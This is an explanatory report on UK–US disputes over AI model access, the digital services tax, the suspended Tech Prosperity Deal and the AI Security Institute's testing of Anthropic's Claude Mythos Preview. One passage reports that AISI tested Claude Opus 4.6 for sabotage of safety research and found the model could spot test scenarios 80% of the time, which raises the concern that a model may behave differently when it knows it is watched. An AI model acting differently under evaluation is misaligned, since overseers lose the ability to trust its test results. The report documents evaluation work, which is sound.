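# UK–US tensions over AI regulation, trade and access to American AI models

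## How Britain came to test American AI models

Since 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States have quarrelled over how Britain taxes and regulates American technology companies, and over whether British testers and customers may use the newest American AI models. The two disputes are hard to separate because Britain gets its most capable AI from the same industry it taxes and regulates. Since early 2024 a British government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tested many American models before their public release. The testing agreements are voluntary, so companies can withdraw.

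### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Models drop out of the category as newer ones arrive, and building new ones is expensive. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for that year's AI Safety Summit, told MPs that OpenAI's GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. He expected the next generation to cost 10 to 100 times as much, and said the companies able to pay were all in the United States, London or China.

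London's place on that list rested on DeepMind, a British laboratory that Google owns. The leading Western models now come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Britain buys from them. It is "not home to any major AI developers", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

If Britain lost access to American models, it could fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which their makers cannot take back. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed American models. The Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Losing American models would therefore set a British business back by months rather than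 years, at least on this one skill. Open-weight models would help a testing body much less, because its purpose is to see what a new model can do before everyone else has it.

### The institute and its powers

Rishi Sunak's government launched AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce that Ian Hogarth had chaired for about six months and whose advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Emran Mian, the civil servant responsible, told MPs that the government created the institute because companies were testing their own products while rushing to market, and because the science of testing was so new that public money would help it develop. Clifford added that private firms do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them. He said OpenAI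 had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and he doubted that anyone would wait so long again.

At the summit, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. They were seven American firms that had already made safety promises to the White House, plus France's Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company. When an MP pressed Clifford on how binding the agreement was, he answered that it was not a law and that in theory "they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow."

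That is still the legal position. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "not a regulator" but a secondary check, with no responsibility for release decisions and no intention of declaring any system safe. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, welcomed a government plan to put it on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. A year later a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and promised no new powers (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still relied on the companies'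 goodwill and that only legislation would change this.

Money has been less of a problem. The institute began with £100 million for its first two financial years. In June 2025 the government allocated it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, out of £2 billion for its wider AI plan. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the £240 million covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

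### What happens in a pre-release test

AISI cannot test every model. It says it chooses which ones to test based on how dangerous they are likely to be, which it estimates partly from the computing power used to train them, and how widely their makers intend to release them.

The company then lets testers send questions to the model through a connection it controls. It does not normally hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In 2023 the government asked only for the form of access the public would get and a promise that future versions would not be trained on the testers' questions.

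Companies have since gone well beyond that. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the institute received while probing the company's defences against biological misuse:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- "helpful-only" models, which answer requests that the public version refuses
- internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that watch for dangerous use

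OpenAI also switched off certain protections during the work, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar list and adds live scores from the filters that detect harmful requests. Weakened models are useful to testers because a refusal doesn't show what a model is capable of. A model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse, and an attacker could get past that training.

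Even so, this is access from the outside. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box testers see only what the model writes, grey-box testers see some of its internal workings, and white-box testers see all of them and can retrain the model. On this scale, a helpful-only model is still a black box if the tester can only read its answers. The paper argues that deeper access would catch dangers that questioning misses. It accepts that deeper access would also raise the risk of leaks and take up company staff time, but suggests that practices from other industries could manage both problems.

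Time is the tighter constraint. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, sets out three tiers of testing. Automated checks take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, specialists spend one to two weeks attacking the model by hand. A big jump in capability calls for several weeks of expert work, sometimes including trials with human volunteers. The institute called this its ideal, but it had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen that was made with an AI model's help and then spot-checked, lists eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for misaligned behaviour, in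 early 2026, took three working days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by comparison, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations.

AISI allots about three working days to its lightest checks. Apollo Research, a private tester that examined the same Opus model, decided it could not say anything useful without substantially more experiments and gave no formal assessment. Some of AISI's work is not rushed to meet a launch date. It attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, through two product releases, with meetings roughly every week.

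The testers check whether a model can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether it can act for long stretches without supervision, how it affects people and society, and whether its safeguards have weaknesses. Sets of questions give quick results. In agent tests, the model gets tools and a task, such as finding a hidden string of text on a target computer. Experts also try to get dangerous help from the model in conversation. The slowest method compares people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, and it comes closest to measuring whether the model makes a would-be attacker more capable.

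One example is AISI's work on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic reported in the system card (the safety document published with a model). AISI tested whether the model would sabotage safety research if Anthropic used it internally, and saw no instance of it. But when given two conversations, the model could tell which was a test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. AISI warned that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The testing was also short, so the clean result is useful but far from a guarantee that the model won't sabotage research.

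The findings go to the company and the British government, and AISI publishes a selection. The company has no legal duty to fix a fault, delay a release or disclose what the testers found. OpenAI and Anthropic both report changing their safeguards after AISI's work, and Anthropic says it restructured its own. This seems likely, since a flaw does a company less harm if testers find it before an attacker does. But these are the companies' own accounts, and they concern faults that a company would want to fix anyway. The arrangement would face a harder test if a finding called for shelving a profitable model.

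The United States has a counterpart in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (NIST, 2024). CAISI also works through voluntary agreements with the companies, and it had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

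### What counts as protectionism

Protectionism means government measures that favour domestic firms over foreign ones, classically by keeping foreign goods out. A tariff on steel, for example, makes imports more expensive, so domestic steelmakers sell more steel and charge their customers more for it.

In September 2026, after Anthropic had not let AISI test a new model, British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* takes the phrase from the Financial Times. The officials were objecting to American technology being withheld, rather than to barriers against British goods.

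A tariff shelters the home producer from rivals, whereas holding back a model may lose its producer foreign sales, and any benefit goes to domestic users whose foreign competitors don't have it. The closest equivalent in trade policy is an export restriction, as when a grain-growing country limits sales abroad after a bad harvest to keep bread cheap at home. Protectionism, strictly defined, also requires government involvement. A company that decides by itself not to serve foreigners is not practising protectionism, but the word fits if a government orders the decision or pressures the company until it complies. By applying the phrase to companies, the officials therefore assumed an answer to the still open question of who had made the decision.

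The US accuses Britain of favouring domestic firms over American ones. Its main complaint is about the digital services tax, a 2% levy on the UK revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces, and it objects to some British regulation on similar grounds. These measures do not name a nationality, but the US argues that they fall mostly on American companies. The dispute is therefore about whether a rule can favour domestic firms by its effect alone.

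### Why a company might withhold a model

There are three broad explanations when a British tester or customer cannot get an American model. The first is domestic preference, where the US government, or a company acting at its urging, wants Americans to have the advantage. The second is security screening, where officials want to know how dangerous a model is before it goes abroad. The third is the company's own caution, which may be commercial (scarce computing capacity, secrets that could leak) or legal (fear of breaking an export rule or a contract).

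The most telling evidence of whether officials are restricting a model out of domestic preference or for security is who else is denied access. Under domestic preference, an ordinary American firm would get the model while a trusted British one would not. A security screen should exclude most Americans too, and should make exceptions for an allied government's testers sooner than for commercial customers. Access should also follow once a security review ends, whereas a policy of preference has no such end point. Screening should be strictest for models with strong hacking or biological skills, so if officials hold back weak and strong models alike, danger is probably not their reason.

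In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its model from AISI within weeks of OpenAI submitting one. A uniform rule from Washington would not produce this difference, which suggests that company caution played a part. The evidence is not decisive, because the two models also differed.

That same month, the White House asked companies to let US agencies review new models before British testers saw them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior US official justified the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies". That reason may fit more than one explanation of why the White House made the request.

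These explanations can also be linked. A company recently hurt by a government order may restrict its next model without being told to, and from London that looks the same as a commercial decision or a private instruction. Signs of such caution would be restrictions broader than any rule requires, or a company loosening them as soon as officials signal that they do not object. Without those signs, outsiders depend on the company's own explanation, and NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic gave AISI none in the September case.

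## The Tech Prosperity Deal and the digital services tax

In December 2025 the United States suspended an agreement to work with Britain on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American officials wanted trade concessions and had no complaint about AI safety. A clause in the agreement let them hold back the technology work in the meantime.

### The trade deal of May 2025

On 8 May 2025 President Trump and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the Economic Prosperity Deal, Washington's first agreement with any country since Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April. The White House's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025) contains a few specific exchanges and a long list of subjects for later negotiation. Britain would admit 13,000 tonnes of American beef and 1.4 billion litres of American ethanol duty-free. The United States would charge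 a 10% tariff on up to 100,000 British cars, and would lower its steel tariffs once Britain met American requirements on supply chains and plant ownership. Chorlins (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, noted the following week that almost all other British goods sold to America still faced a 10% tariff.

The deal is not legally binding, and either government can end it by writing to the other. Both governments affirmed that imported food must meet the importing country's standards. They promised only to negotiate an ambitious set of digital trade provisions, and the digital services tax does not appear in the text.

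The digital services tax had come up in the talks. That spring British officials looked for ways to soften its effect on American companies without reducing revenue, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. Even this flexibility drew criticism in London, where Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025) argued that a concession would be unpopular from a government that had cut welfare, and could undermine its wider attempts to regulate big technology companies.

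When the deal came out, Britain said the tax "remains unchanged". A day later, according to TaxWatch, a British group that investigates tax avoidance, Starmer would not guarantee that further digital talks would not change it, and spoke of "ongoing discussions". In June, Canada scrapped its own digital tax to restart trade talks with Trump. Britain still planned to keep its tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure* (2025).

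### The technology memorandum and its condition

The May text mentioned continuing talks on a "transformative technology partnership". These talks produced the Technology Prosperity Deal, usually called the Tech Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Trump's state visit.

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* covers AI, nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. On AI, the governments intended to set up joint research programmes between their science agencies, give researchers access to computing power and promote exports of each other's chips, data centres and models. They also intended AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, to develop best practice for measuring AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced ones and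 exchange staff.

BritishAmerican Business' *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by a transatlantic trade group, counts 27 commitments in the memorandum, but the memorandum creates no legal obligations and requires neither government to spend anything. Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK US Tech Prosperity Deal* called it a "vague word salad" with no money committed and a leisurely timetable of a ministerial working group within six months and a review each year.

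Under Section III, the memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal. Neither document defines substantive progress, sets a date for measuring it or names anyone to judge it, so each government decides for itself. The Economic Prosperity Deal covers beef, cars, steel, medicines and the recognition of product-testing bodies. An American official unhappy about any of these can therefore conclude that progress is lacking, which would stop the work on AI even if nobody had a complaint about it.

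The condition also gives a government a faster way out than the memorandum's formal exit, which requires written notice and, if the two sides can't agree on an end date, a 180-day wait. A government that decides the condition has not been met can treat the memorandum as not yet in operation, without giving notice. It can also reverse that decision at any time, which makes this route much more useful for bargaining than leaving. Britain could in principle have done the same over steel, which the two sides were still discussing in December, but it wanted the deal more, so the threat would have had little effect.

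### The companies' £31 billion

Two days before the signing, the British government announced that American firms had committed £31 billion to AI infrastructure and related technology in the UK. TechInformed lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and CoreWeave (which rents out computing power) among them. Microsoft committed £22 billion and Google £5 billion, together nearly nine-tenths of the total.

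Press coverage soon attached this figure to the memorandum, which names no company and no sum of money. Capacity's *US ices out the UK* (2025), for instance, described the suspension as stopping a £31 billion deal. The pledges were firms' announcements of their own plans, and only the firms could carry them out or drop them. Washington could not cancel Microsoft's investment by suspending the memorandum, and London could not force Microsoft to go ahead with it.

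Capacity reported that the pause would not halt existing projects, though it might affect the timing and scale of later ones. Some of the investment was already under way. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in the same week that it announced its £5 billion investment, although it had started building long before the deal. OpenAI later shelved a planned British data centre. Microsoft's pledge runs to 2028, so it is too early to say whether the company has kept it, and Microsoft decides what spending counts towards it.

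The British government had itself promised an "AI growth zone" in north-east England, which it said could bring 5,000 jobs and up to £30 billion of private investment. After the suspension, Capacity described the zone as "in limbo". The zone needed both public support and companies willing to build there, so doubts about the companies' plans could delay it even if no American official mentioned it.

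### How the tax works

The digital services tax dates from April 2020. It applies only to groups that earn more than £500 million a year worldwide from search engines, social media services and online marketplaces, including more than £25 million from users in Britain, as LBC explains. The first £25 million of British revenue is exempt.

A search engine company with £1 billion of liable British revenue would have £975 million taxed at 2% after the £25 million allowance, so it would owe £19.5 million. With a 20% profit margin, it would lose just under 10% of its £200 million profit to the tax. With a 5% margin, it would lose 39% of its £50 million profit. The usual complaint about taxes on revenue is that they take a larger share of profit from businesses with thinner margins. The law softens this a little by letting very low-margin businesses choose a smaller charge, and those that make a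 loss pay nothing.

By most accounts, the digital services tax raises about £800 million a year, which implies roughly £40 billion of taxable revenue. The Canary (2026) gives a newer figure of £944 million. The government's fiscal watchdog expects the tax to raise £1.4 billion in 2030/31, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025).

AI assistants are not among the three taxed services. On a plain reading, the tax does not cover chatbot subscriptions or businesses' payments for access to a model. It does cover Google's advertising revenue from its search engine, including when an AI-written answer appears above the links. An assistant that searches the web and carries advertising is a harder case, because it does much the same job as a search engine, and the tax authority or a court might treat it as one. In September 2026 a group of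 campaigning organisations asked the government to extend the tax to AI companies, in a letter published as Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). Their request suggests that the tax does not already cover those companies.

The companies with the most at stake in the tax therefore only partly overlap with those AISI most depends on. Google is in both groups, but Anthropic sells access to models, which the tax does not cover. Extending the tax to cover such sales would give every major American AI developer its own reason to join the lobbying against it.

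### Whom the tax falls on

The American complaint about who pays the digital services tax has some support. According to *Is the Digital Services Tax a tariff?*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, five American companies, including Amazon, Google and eBay, reputedly pay the vast majority of it. A tax that in practice falls on foreign sellers but not domestic ones has an effect close to that of a tariff.

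The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that large technology companies support, goes further and says the tax directly targets American firms. It pointed TaxWatch to a 2021 US government investigation, which cited British officials' statements as evidence that they meant to target American firms. US officials also say such taxes hurt consumers.

TaxWatch obtained data that it says contradict the claim that the tax falls overwhelmingly on American technology giants. Both sides could be partly right, because a tax can draw most of its money from a few American firms while a fair number of other companies also pay it. The claim of deliberate targeting is weakened by the fact that the tax does not cover cloud computing or film streaming, which American firms also dominate. The high thresholds better support the American side, because they spare most British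 companies that might otherwise have paid.

Britain justifies the tax by arguing that these businesses gain value from their British users even when they book little taxable profit in Britain. Lacey (2026) argues in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, a piece for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, that Google, Amazon and Meta use international structures to pay very little tax. The group added in its September letter that they often pay a lower rate than high-street shops. Britain introduced the tax as a stopgap until governments agreed on how to tax multinationals, but Chatham House notes that they never did.

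The Oxford article calls the argument about users "highly questionable", partly because it requires tax officials to work out exactly how a user's activity produced a given sale. In November 2025 the Treasury repeated that it meant the tax to be temporary, but on the same day the watchdog forecast revenue from the tax five years ahead. An American negotiator could reasonably doubt that Britain will give up the money without pressure.

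### The suspension

Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, kept the tax in her Budget of 26 November 2025. On 1 December the two governments announced an agreement on medicines under the Economic Prosperity Deal, in which the United States would exempt British drugs from one set of tariffs and hold off on penalties over British drug pricing, according to IBFD's *United States to Remove Tariffs on UK Pharmaceuticals, Suspend Section 301 Actions*. But the following week, while the business and science secretaries were in Washington for trade talks, the United States suspended the technology memorandum. British officials confirmed the suspension to the Financial Times on 15 December.

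Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, defended the decision by citing Section III. He wrote that he hoped to resume work once Britain had made "substantial progress in implementing its commitments" under the Economic Prosperity Deal. ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* carries the statement. The medicines agreement, at most two weeks old, was evidently not enough. Kratsios did not list the missing commitments in the statement, and because the trade deal is mostly a programme of negotiations, Britain would have found it hard to prove that it had met them.

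The frustration was over British rules on food and industrial goods, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Cyprus Mail (2025). Britain had a decent answer on food, because the May text confirms that imports must meet the standards of the country they enter. The US would reply that the same text promises to improve access for farm products, and that this promise means little if the rules keeping those products out never change.

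Whether the tax played a part is less clear. *Washington suspends tech deal with UK* (Gale, 2025) reports that an unnamed British official told the Financial Times the tax was "a red herring" and that the two sides were down to some of the most difficult issues. The documents partly support this, since the trade deal Kratsios appealed to doesn't mention the tax. But City AM quoted a British official briefed on the talks who included digital taxes among the American demands, along with food standards and industrial regulation. According to Capacity, the New York Times, which broke the story, also mentioned the tax.

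The official who dismissed the tax as a cause of the suspension also had a motive, because the government had just decided to keep the tax and did not want the public to blame that decision for the loss of a flagship agreement. The timing proves little either way, since the suspension came soon after the Budget but also during talks on steel, whisky and critical minerals. The tax was most likely one of several grievances that December, and not yet the biggest.

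The British government called the relationship strong and said it looked forward to resuming work "as quickly as possible", according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Privately, the official who spoke of the American demands called the move "hardball negotiating" and added, "We'll stand our ground."

Tim Bierley of the campaign group Global Justice Now told ITPro that each concession would only invite further demands from corporate America. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, regretted the suspension but wanted Britain to do more about barriers to digital trade, including taxes and regulators whose powers he considered unchecked. The United States also objected to the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from harmful content.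 Canada's experience partly supports both views, since giving up its tax restarted the trade talks but also showed Washington that the pressure worked.

The direct damage to AI testing seems to have been small. The suspension covered planned work between AISI and CAISI, but the memorandum leaves existing agreements between the two countries untouched, and AISI gets its access to American models from the companies. Within weeks of the suspension, it was testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. No American official publicly asked the companies to shut AISI out, and no British customer lost access to a model. Washington withheld government cooperation that Britain wanted in order to get something else. The same reasoning would apply to model access if that ever became what Britain wanted most.

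### The tariff threats of 2026

Neither government appears to have announced a restart of the memorandum in 2026. The argument moved to tariffs, and to the tax itself.

In April Trump threatened a "big tariff" on Britain unless it dropped the tax. He said the charge would be "equal or greater" than what Britain was collecting, LBC reported. Britain sold the United States roughly £60 billion of goods in 2024, so a tariff of under 1.5% on all of them would be enough to match £800 million of tax. Relations were already poor because Starmer had refused to involve Britain in a conflict in the Middle East. Earlier that month Trump had told Sky News that the terms of the trade deal "can always be changed".

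Ingham (2026) reported in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* that by late June the threat had grown to a 100% tariff on any country with a digital services tax. The tariff would override trade agreements with Britain, whether signed or still in preparation, according to *الممثل التجاري الأمريكي : ترامب لا يمزح بشأن فرض رسوم 100% على بريطانيا* from the Egyptian news site El Balad. This would be more than proportionate retaliation, because a 100% tariff doubles the price of a good at the border and many British exporters would lose their American customers.

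In August, after Andy Burnham had succeeded Starmer, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told him and his chancellor, John Healey, that the threat was "not a bluff". He said Britain was using American companies as "piggy banks". The Spectator Australia (2026) reports that he also renewed the threat to tear up the trade deal. But according to El Balad, Greer also said that Washington would set no artificial deadline and was willing to keep talking, which makes the threat look more like an opening for negotiation than a decision already made.

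British signals were mixed. El Balad described the tax as a red line for the government, popular at home and worth nearly £1 billion a year, but noted that a 100% tariff might cost the country far more. A day after the Spectator's report, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported what it called a concession. Campaigners' September letter urging ministers to hold firm followed about a month later.

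Healey presented his Budget on 28 October. *UK Autumn Budget 2026* (Amdor, Brown and colleagues, 2026) does not list a change to the digital services tax among its headline measures. One reason to keep the tax may be the revenue it raises. *Budget 2026* (Lacey, 2026) puts the Budget's revenue-raising measures at £6.5 billion by 2030-31. The digital services tax should bring in £1.4 billion that year, so scrapping it would cancel more than a fifth of the revenue from those measures.

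In early December 2026 the tax therefore appears to remain at 2%, its rate before the threats, and Trump has not carried out his own threats. London Loves Business' *‘No problem’ says Labour as Trump administration takes aim at BBC* reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was still claiming that Britain had the best terms of trade with the United States of any country. He was answering questions about a new dispute over a proposal to make subscribers to Netflix and other streaming services pay the BBC licence fee, which the US State Department had criticised as harmful to American companies. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reported that the department had also just restated its opposition to digital services taxes, this time to warn the European Union against a bloc-wide version.

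## Claude Mythos Preview: early access for Britain in April 2026

In April 2026, the month Trump first threatened a "big tariff" over the digital services tax, the American company Anthropic let the British government test Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was refusing to sell to the public. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This is staged access, in which a company releases a model first to selected users and only later, or never, to everyone else. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI.

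### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill with code. A model that can understand and change complicated software can also find its flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the program's makers. Attackers can use these flaws to break in if defenders don't find and repair them first.

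Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Its *Project Glasswing* page names eleven launch partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but it did not name them.

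Members could use the model through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and set a price of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model produced. It also gave $4 million to groups working on the security of open-source software.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. This brought the total to roughly 200, four times the original number, according to CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice in general terms, saying that each member maintains code where a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most members,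 a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet its security requirements before using the model.

A rule based on how many people an attack could reach favours the makers of widely used software, most of whom are American. It still helps British organisations, because a hospital that runs Microsoft software benefits when Microsoft repairs it. But it does not help them with software they have written themselves, and large banks have a great deal of it.

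By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed only 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports less quickly.

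### What AISI found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview before its release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model searches for hidden text on a target computer. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of the hardest of these tasks, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

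Those tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires many in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, which would cost up to $2,500 per attempt at Anthropic's input price, before any discount. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times, which no earlier model had done. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

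Because the model made only ten attempts, its three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network was also easier to attack than most real ones, since nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

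Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that run industrial machinery. It got stuck on the network's ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the machinery.

AISI later received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this stronger version as the one that Glasswing members had been using since 7 April. If so, AISI's first results understated the capabilities that Glasswing members already had access to. Any pre-release test can understate a model's capabilities if the company keeps improving the model after handing it over.

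Epoch AI, a research group, also looked into complaints that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit known flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It was less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Glasswing's members found more flaws than before, but they also had up to $100 million of free computing for the search. When the model examined curl, a heavily audited piece of open-source software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

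### The warnings to British business

On 15 April two ministers, Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders. In Kendall and Jarvis (2026), *AI cyber threats*, they reported that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had tested before. They asked businesses to do three things:

- discuss cyber risk at board level and rehearse a response to a serious attack
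- get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme covering basics such as updates, passwords and backups
- follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and join its free early warning service

They also wrote that these are the same measures the government recommends against ordinary hackers.

The ministers overstated one of AISI's findings when they wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's published estimate covers only the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but AISI said it was unclear whether they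 marked a new one. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to show how far ahead it was.

Regulators then advised the firms they oversee. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services on 21 April. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) called Mythos "incrementally more capable" than earlier models, a milder description than the ministers had given of the same AISI evaluation. Black told operators to assess the risks and take appropriate measures. The Bank of England, the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) arranged to brief banks, insurers and exchanges, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. In mid-May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement urging firms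 to repair flaws faster and consider automated defences, but said it set no new expectations.

### The banks' wait for access

The advice covered how firms could protect themselves against models like Mythos. Banks also wanted to run Mythos on their own systems, and the government was trying to arrange it. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) described talks on supervised early access for British firms, especially in finance. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that on 16 April Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland and northern Europe, said British financial institutions would get the model "in the next week".

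UK banks were still waiting for access six weeks later. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (Milliken, 2026) also quoted him as saying he could not explain why the process differed between companies. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported American resistance to a longer partner list, which fits his account.

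US government intervention cannot fully explain why British banks lacked access, though. JPMorganChase was a launch partner weeks before the White House's objection became public, and no British bank was. Anthropic's initial list therefore favoured American lenders, perhaps only because it began with companies it knew. By mid-July, after the US government had restricted the successor models, the few banks in Britain with access were mainly the British operations of American lenders, according to Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks said that big British lenders still had no date for access.

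### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI took a different approach on 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, when it said it would extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual security workers and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's models refuse fewer requests from applicants who prove their identity and show that they do defensive work. The most thoroughly vetted could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which the company had trained to be even more permissive. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

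By May OpenAI offered three levels of access, which its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got a version that would help with most security work, such as analysing malicious software. A small group protecting critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help with test attacks on systems they had permission to attack. OpenAI did not intend the Cyber version to be significantly more capable than the ordinary one. It sold everyone the same underlying ability and restricted what they could do with it, whereas Anthropic restricted access to the model itself.

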